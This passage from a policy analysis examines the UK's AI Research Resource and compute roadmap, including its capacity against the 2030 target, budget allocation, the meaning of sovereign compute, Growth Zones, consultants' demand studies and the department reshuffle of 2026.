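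Listed speeds also don't account for the time that chips spend waiting for data from memory or from each other. Developers who train large models usually get less than half the listed speed. Ten thousand chips add the same amount to AIRR's total whether they are in one building, where they can train a single large model together, or scattered across several data centres, where they mostly cannot. DSIT seems to know this, because it promised in the roadmap that UKRI would build a library of real research workloads for choosing future machines. Timing AIRR on those workloads each year would be a much better test of growth than adding up manufacturers' figures.

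In September 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it had 100,000 Hopper chips working at one site in Memphis. If AIRR reaches its target of 420 AI exaFLOPS in 2030, it will have about the capacity that site had six years earlier. The models AIRR could train several times a year would be far smaller than the AI companies' models, though Clifford never proposed matching those companies.

### What was running by December 2026

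Three AIRR machines exist, and the rest of the expansion consists of rented capacity and a supercomputer that had no site when DSIT last described it. The capacities given here for Dawn and Zenith are estimates based on Intel's specifications and the government's statement about growth at Cambridge.

| System | Site | Cost | AI exaFLOPS | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | Bristol | £225 million | 21 | running |
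| Dawn | Cambridge | part of a £250 million first stage shared with Isambard-AI | 1 to 2 | running |
| Zenith | Cambridge | £36 million | 4 to 9 | open to applications by August 2026 |
| AIRR Cloud | rented | £250 million including VAT | no published figure | call for users opened July 2026 |
| Heterogeneous supercomputer | undecided in August 2026 | £750 million | no published figure | due in 2028 and 2029/30 |

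Isambard-AI took its first ordinary users in August 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. In January 2026 ministers announced a sixfold increase in computing power, but only at the Cambridge site, which had AIRR's smaller machine. The resulting machine is called Zenith. UKRI offers newcomers up to 10,000 hours of chip time on Isambard-AI and Zenith, according to its *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*.

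If the Cambridge site now has six times Dawn's capacity, AIRR has grown from 21 AI exaFLOPS to between 26 and 32. Steady growth towards the target of 420 would have brought it to about 45 by December 2026. This shortfall is not very worrying in itself, because supercomputers add capacity in large steps. But the increase is too small for Zenith to be the facility ministers promised in January 2025, which was supposed to double AIRR.

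The cloud contract could fill part of the gap. Notices on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, describe a core of reserved capacity with an option to rent more. The estimated start slipped from March to May 2026. On 17 July, the government added a call for cloud access to its official page, *AI Research Resource* (2026), but at the end of that month DSIT still described the service as a future addition. The contract is estimated to end in March 2030. Unless ministers renew it, AIRR will lose the rented chips before the end of 2030, the year it is supposed to reach 420.

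Most of the growth therefore depends on the £750 million machine, which the prime minister announced at London Tech Week in June 2026. "Heterogeneous" means that it will combine several kinds of chip. In DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), officials asked research organisations to offer a site by 10 August, and reserved the right to drop the process at any time. The first phase, using up to 10 megawatts, should open in early 2028. The full machine should follow in the 2029/30 financial year and use 20 to 30 megawatts. The team behind Isambard-AI wants to build a bigger machine in the field opposite, as Olson (2026) reports in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*

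In theory, this one machine could come close to meeting the target. Isambard-AI delivers 21 AI exaFLOPS using about 5 megawatts. If the new chips are four times as efficient, as Clifford assumed for 2030, a machine using 20 to 30 megawatts would deliver roughly 340 to 500 AI exaFLOPS. The lower end is more likely, since the government will have to buy some of the chips well before 2030.

The budget is also enough only if the government buys late. Isambard-AI cost about £11 million per AI exaFLOPS, including its building. Adding another 400 exaFLOPS for £1 billion would mean paying £2.5 million each, less than a quarter of that price. At the rate of improvement Clifford assumed, chips would become that cheap around the middle of 2028. Waiting is therefore good value, but it leaves researchers with little new capacity of their own until then. Isambard-AI will be five years old in July 2030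 and probably due for replacement, so newer machines may have to supply all 420 exaFLOPS.

Over half of the new machine's budget is for specialised hardware, mainly chips designed for inference (running finished models). DSIT set aside £150 million to buy novel inference chips from companies still developing them and planned another £250 million for further specialised hardware. The remaining £350 million must cover conventional AI chips, the data centre and its equipment. DSIT has a reasonable argument for this, because it expects inference to make up most of the demand for AI computing. But Clifford's first reason for a twentyfold expansion was to train several models a year, and chips built only for inference would count towards the 420 even though they wouldn't train any models.

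## Public and sovereign compute: whom the roadmap serves

The target of 420 AI exaFLOPS was one item in the UK Compute Roadmap, which Peter Kyle presented to Parliament in July 2025. The roadmap set out four aims for DSIT: to build a modern public computing system for research, to direct its computing time towards national priorities, to get large AI data centres built in Britain, and to develop "sovereign, secure and sustainable" computing technology. Nearly all the public money in the roadmap goes to the first aim. For the data centres, DSIT looked to private companies, which it expected to supply the vast majority of the country's computing power.

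### What the £2 billion covers

Ministers committed "up to £2 billion" by 2030. Up to £750 million of this is for the Edinburgh supercomputer and about £1 billion is for AIRR. A quarter of the AIRR money is for the first stage and the rest is for 2027 onwards. That leaves at most £250 million for everything else, including software, data and training.

That is a small share, given the problems DSIT described. It said that capacity was too low, machines served single disciplines and did not work together, access rules were confusing, and software and skills were not coordinated with the hardware. Most of the public machines would also reach the end of their lives within 18 months.

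DSIT intends National Supercomputing Centres to address much of this. Each centre is meant to run powerful machines, prepare large data sets, develop software, train specialists and help newcomers, including small firms. DSIT named EPCC in Edinburgh as the first and promised to designate others later. The idea builds on what EPCC already did, so its test will be whether the later centres get money for staff as well as hardware.

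Two of the promises about Edinburgh now look less credible. DSIT projected a machine fast enough to have ranked among the world's top five in mid-2025, when that required about 0.56 exaflops. UKRI has since promised only a place in the top 50. DSIT also said the machine's successor would arrive "with no loss of service", but ARCHER2's users did not get that continuity.

### Who gets time on the machines

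DSIT thought the old system for sharing out machine time put too much weight on keeping the machines busy and too little on results. For AIRR it promised faster decisions and "big bets over small wins". Anyone may apply, but DSIT does not intend to spread capacity thinly, a policy it called "inclusivity, but not equality". There are three routes:

- General use: short projects by academics, public bodies and companies, with a simple application.
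- Mission-driven research: longer projects in fields that the government chooses, such as fusion, new materials and medicine.
- Dedicated time for two government bodies, the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for dangers, and Sovereign AI, which backs British start-ups. Each decides for itself how to use its share.

DSIT did not publish the size of each route's share, which matters more than the principles. A newcomer can get 10,000 chip-hours on Isambard-AI, which the whole machine gets through in under two hours. A thousand such projects would use about a fifth of the machine's annual capacity. The general route could therefore serve many people with relatively little compute, but only if the other two routes leave room for it.

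In 2023 Whittlestone and colleagues wanted heavy users of public compute to show that they would use it responsibly. DSIT's allocation principles contain no such condition. Safety research gets guaranteed time through the AI Security Institute, which is useful, but the government does not learn from this how other users are using the machines.

### Growth Zones

An AI Growth Zone is an area where the government helps developers get land, planning permission and electricity for very large data centres. DSIT forecast that Britain would need at least 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity suitable for AI by 2030, three times what it had in 2025. The department wanted several zones able to supply at least 500 megawatts each, and one able to supply more than a gigawatt.

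Together, the public machines (Isambard-AI, the Edinburgh supercomputer and AIRR's planned £750 million machine) should use roughly 50 to 60 megawatts, or about 1% of the 6 gigawatts. So for most British companies, the terms on which private data centres sell capacity will matter much more than AIRR's rules.

Critics have questioned the forecast. In *Inside the reality of Britain’s data centre boom*, Alexander (2026) mapped the industry and found that much of the existing capacity is unused. DSIT had already partly answered this point when it said that most British data centres lack the power density and design that AI needs. An empty hall built for ordinary office computing may be little use for training models. Still, unused capacity is a reason to ask developers for evidence of customers before giving them priority for scarce grid connections.

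### The missing detail

techUK (2025), whose members include companies that build and sell computing, welcomed the money and the direction but complained that DSIT had not explained how it would carry out the plan. That was surprising, it wrote, "since the role of a roadmap needs to be clarifying delivery". It wanted to know how machine time would be shared out, where the Scottish and Welsh Growth Zones would be, how the government would help users to get commercial cloud computing, and how new British chips would get from the laboratory to large data centres. It also found no plan for a reliable supply of chips.

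The government has filled some of these gaps. Ministers have named Growth Zones in Scotland and Wales. UKRI has set up a network of four national compute resources, a step towards the single system that DSIT promised. Users apply for AIRR through one website run by UKRI and the universities of Bristol and Cambridge, according to Find a Tender. The £250 million cloud contract resolves the question about commercial capacity, at least for AIRR's own users.

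The cloud contract is in tension with another of DSIT's principles, though. In the roadmap, DSIT promised to use many suppliers to avoid depending on one. A later notice on Find a Tender was for a single company to manage the whole cloud service. That company could draw on several cloud providers, which would reduce the risk, but AIRR's cloud service would still depend on one contract.

Starmer's government announced a £1.1 billion package for AI hardware in June 2026 (Koopman, 2026, *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain's AI chip race*). The package gives British chip designers a better chance of finding a first customer. It does much less to secure the supply of the chips that AIRR's users rely on today, which was techUK's complaint.

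### What makes compute public or sovereign

DSIT defined sovereignty in compute as the ability "to act independently and effectively where it matters most", and explicitly rejected self-sufficiency. It said Britain should be able to allocate computing to national priorities, protect sensitive data and support public services "on our own terms". In practice, this meant capacity located in the UK and in line with national goals, "not just capacity rented from abroad".

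The definition does not match the practice, because a data centre can be in Britain without the government having any say over who uses it. Three questions separate the cases better: who owns the machine, who decides what it does, and who could cut off its chips or software. The first two determine whether compute is public, meaning that the state pays for it and shares it out. Sovereignty depends mainly on the second and third.

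| | Paid for or owned by | Use decided by | Could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | British state; the University of Bristol runs it | government, UKRI and the bodies with reserved time | American suppliers or the American government, slowly |
| Foreign-owned data centre in a Growth Zone | a foreign company | the owner and its customers | the owner or its government, quickly |
| Start-up's time on AIRR from Sovereign AI | British state | Sovereign AI, then the start-up | as for Isambard-AI; Sovereign AI could also end the grant |

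Isambard-AI is clearly public. The government can direct it in an emergency, and DSIT said it would do so for a public health or security threat. But the American companies HPE and Nvidia supplied the machine and its chips, and the United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to some countries. If it did the same to Britain, Isambard-AI would keep running, but Britain would have trouble getting spare parts, software updates and, above all, the replacement the machine will need around 2030. Owning a machine therefore gives Britain a few years' warning, which is an advantage over renting.

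Even the British part of Isambard-AI is hard to classify. Its general-purpose processors use designs from Arm, a company DSIT cited as a national strength. Arm is based in Cambridge, but Japan's SoftBank owns most of it.

A foreign-owned data centre in a Growth Zone passes DSIT's test of location, is subject to British planning, tax and data protection law, and would be hard to move. But its owner can sell all its capacity to customers overseas, and if the owner is American, US authorities can use the 2018 CLOUD Act to demand data it stores in Britain. The government has asked data centre operators to cooperate but has not required them to. According to Alexander, its new covenant with them "encourages" them to help strengthen Britain's security. DSIT's statement that Growth Zones would "ensure we are not reliant on overseas providers" is therefore wrong wherever an overseas provider owns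 the building. Alexander found that American technology companies are taking over the sector.

Sovereign AI is the hardest case. Starmer's government committed up to £500 million to it, and it invests in start-ups and gives them time on AIRR. The machines are public and a British body chooses who uses them, so this computing time is about as sovereign as Isambard-AI. But the products that start-ups develop with it belong to private companies, which foreign buyers may later acquire. The fund's shares would earn the state some of the sale price but would not keep the technology in Britain.

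The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, warns that public compute schemes could simply subsidise incumbent companies, and recommends exploring conditions on users' access. For Sovereign AI, the government could require start-ups to share some results with other researchers, or to repay the cost of their machine time if they move abroad. Such terms would put some founders off, but computing time is worth a lot of money to a young AI company, so the government can ask for something in return.

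Some of Sovereign AI's early work shows how loosely ministers used the word "sovereign". It put £8 million into OpenBind, a British-led project to build an open data set for drug discovery, and arranged partnerships with the American company Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere. DSIT described these partnerships as a way to get a British "stake" in the most advanced AI. They may well bring jobs and access to good models, but the companies still make the decisions about those models in San Francisco and Toronto.

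In September 2026, some British technology executives asked Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, to commit over £20 billion to sovereign AI infrastructure, ten times the roadmap's budget (Koopman, 2026, *Resilience or reliance*). British technology companies would presumably receive a good part of the money. It would buy ownership and control on a much larger scale, but would not by itself remove the dependence on foreign chips, since Britain has no factory that can make the most advanced ones. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) argues that only a few countries will have the capital, computing and power to lead in AI by the end of the decade. If that is right, DSIT was sensible to reject self-sufficiency, but it should have asked for more than that compute be located in Britain.

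### Three studies of use and demand

In November 2026 the government published three consultants' studies of AI compute, which Salmon summarises. London Economics wrote an evaluation of AIRR and a report on the economic return from AI compute, and Technopolis wrote a report on future demand.

The evaluation cost £265,224, according to the government's contract database, Contracts Finder (2025). Officials asked the consultants to assess whether AIRR had improved access to computing and led to more science, better skills, wider use of AI and safer AI, and what had gone badly. London Economics called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of public infrastructure. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. In a survey, the vast majority of users said AIRR's benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths said it had led to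 new innovations, products or services.

The finding about speed is probably the most reliable, because the dates are on record. The survey is weaker because users judged their own success, and people who receive free computing have a reason to praise it. They also had little time to produce anything, since the contract ran from February 2025 to March 2026 and Isambard-AI took its first ordinary users only in August 2025. Many of the reported innovations must therefore be at a very early stage. A better test would be to wait a few years and then compare successful applicants with people who narrowly missed out.

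The report on returns gives a central estimate of £6 in benefits for every £1 of public spending. This seems to be the work that DSIT commissioned in December 2025, when, according to Contracts Finder, it paid London Economics £214,423 to develop a framework for quantifying the benefits of AI compute. Most of AIRR's expansion has yet to happen, so the estimate must depend heavily on assumptions about what researchers will discover and what they would have done without the machines. If many of them could have rented similar chips, the true return is lower.

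The same firm had already valued the old national supercomputer. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK’s national supercomputer* (2026) gives a return of £8.30 for every £1, and more than £4.2 billion of benefits over five years. UKRI, which paid for ARCHER2, commissioned that study too. The two studies are weak evidence that simulation gives a better return than AI, because ARCHER2 is near the end of its life and the AI programme has barely begun. But they do not support the claim, made by an unnamed official in 2024, that a machine for simulation made "little strategic sense".

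According to Contracts Finder, Technopolis had a £162,290 contract to estimate demand by asking users what they need and adding up the answers. Technopolis and London Economics' questionnaire, *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, asked each organisation or research group for one reply covering its current use, expected growth and difficulties in getting access. techUK's *Call for input* passed the questionnaire on to the industry. Technopolis warns that users of the national machines are probably over-represented among those who replied.

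Salmon reports an estimate of 33 to 40 billion Nvidia H100 chip-hours a year at present, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Both figures should be treated with caution, because the present one seems too high for Britain's data centre capacity. It is equivalent to 3.8 to 4.6 million H100s running continuously. At the chip's maximum power of 700 watts, even the lower number would draw about 2.6 gigawatts before cooling. DSIT's forecast implies that Britain had only about 2 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025.

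British users can rent chips abroad, so that alone does not rule the figure out. But Technopolis also estimates that national facilities meet about 15% of demand, which would be at least 5 billion chip-hours. Isambard-AI, by far the largest of AIRR's machines, can supply at most 48 million a year, or about 1% of that. Either the 15% is not a share of chip-hours or the total is far too high, since 15% of a total a hundred times smaller would match Isambard-AI's maximum supply almost exactly.

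Such an error in the unit would affect both years equally, so the roughly thirtyfold rise may still be right. But that figure depends on users' own forecasts, and those who hope for more free computing may forecast high. Ministers could reasonably conclude from the study that demand will rise steeply, but they should not use it to decide how many chips to buy.

Technopolis also counted references to AI in five years of research papers and found the fastest growth in the arts and humanities, at over 200%. A field that starts with few such papers can easily triple its count, and a paper that mentions AI may have needed hardly any computing. Even so, the finding that many disciplines now use AI is hard to reconcile with "big bets over small wins". If demand comes from thousands of modest projects, a policy that concentrates machine time on a few large ones will exclude most of them. Salmon reports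 that just under a third of academic use takes place on national facilities, so many academics have other machines to use, though a historian with no local cluster may not.

The choice is becoming more urgent. London Economics linked the recent strain on AIRR's capacity particularly to the time allocated through Sovereign AI, and time that goes to start-ups is unavailable to the universities that ran those 414 projects.

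### After DSIT

On 22 July 2026 Burnham abolished the department that wrote the roadmap. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) describes where its responsibilities went. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, where a new AI Taskforce and an adviser on AI serve the prime minister. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business ministry, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Telecoms and the government's digital service went to the culture department.

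The Cabinet Office did not say where AIRR or the roadmap would go, but the business department seems to have taken AIRR, since it published the November studies. Ministerial responsibility is less clear. In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, answered a parliamentary question about AIRR's capacity and repeated the £2 billion commitment (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He was still minister for AI when he visited the Edinburgh site in September, but AI strategy and the science budget are no longer in the same department.

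A good argument for the change is that compute policy involves electricity, planning, security and the Treasury as well as science, and a team close to the prime minister can settle disputes between departments that a science secretary could not. The drawback is that the people who set priorities for AI no longer control the budget for the computers. The AI Security Institute, for instance, is now in one department but depends on guaranteed time on computers that another apparently oversees. Growth Zones could involve a third group of officials, because local growth policy moved to a new unit called No. 10 North.

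The roadmap remains on the government's website, labelled as dating from the Starmer government. In November 2026 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into the country's computing infrastructure. Kyle had defended the Edinburgh cancellation to the same committee two years earlier. According to Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026), the committee is examining whether current policy can deliver enough data centres suitable for AI, as well as electricity costs, grid connections and access to advanced processors.
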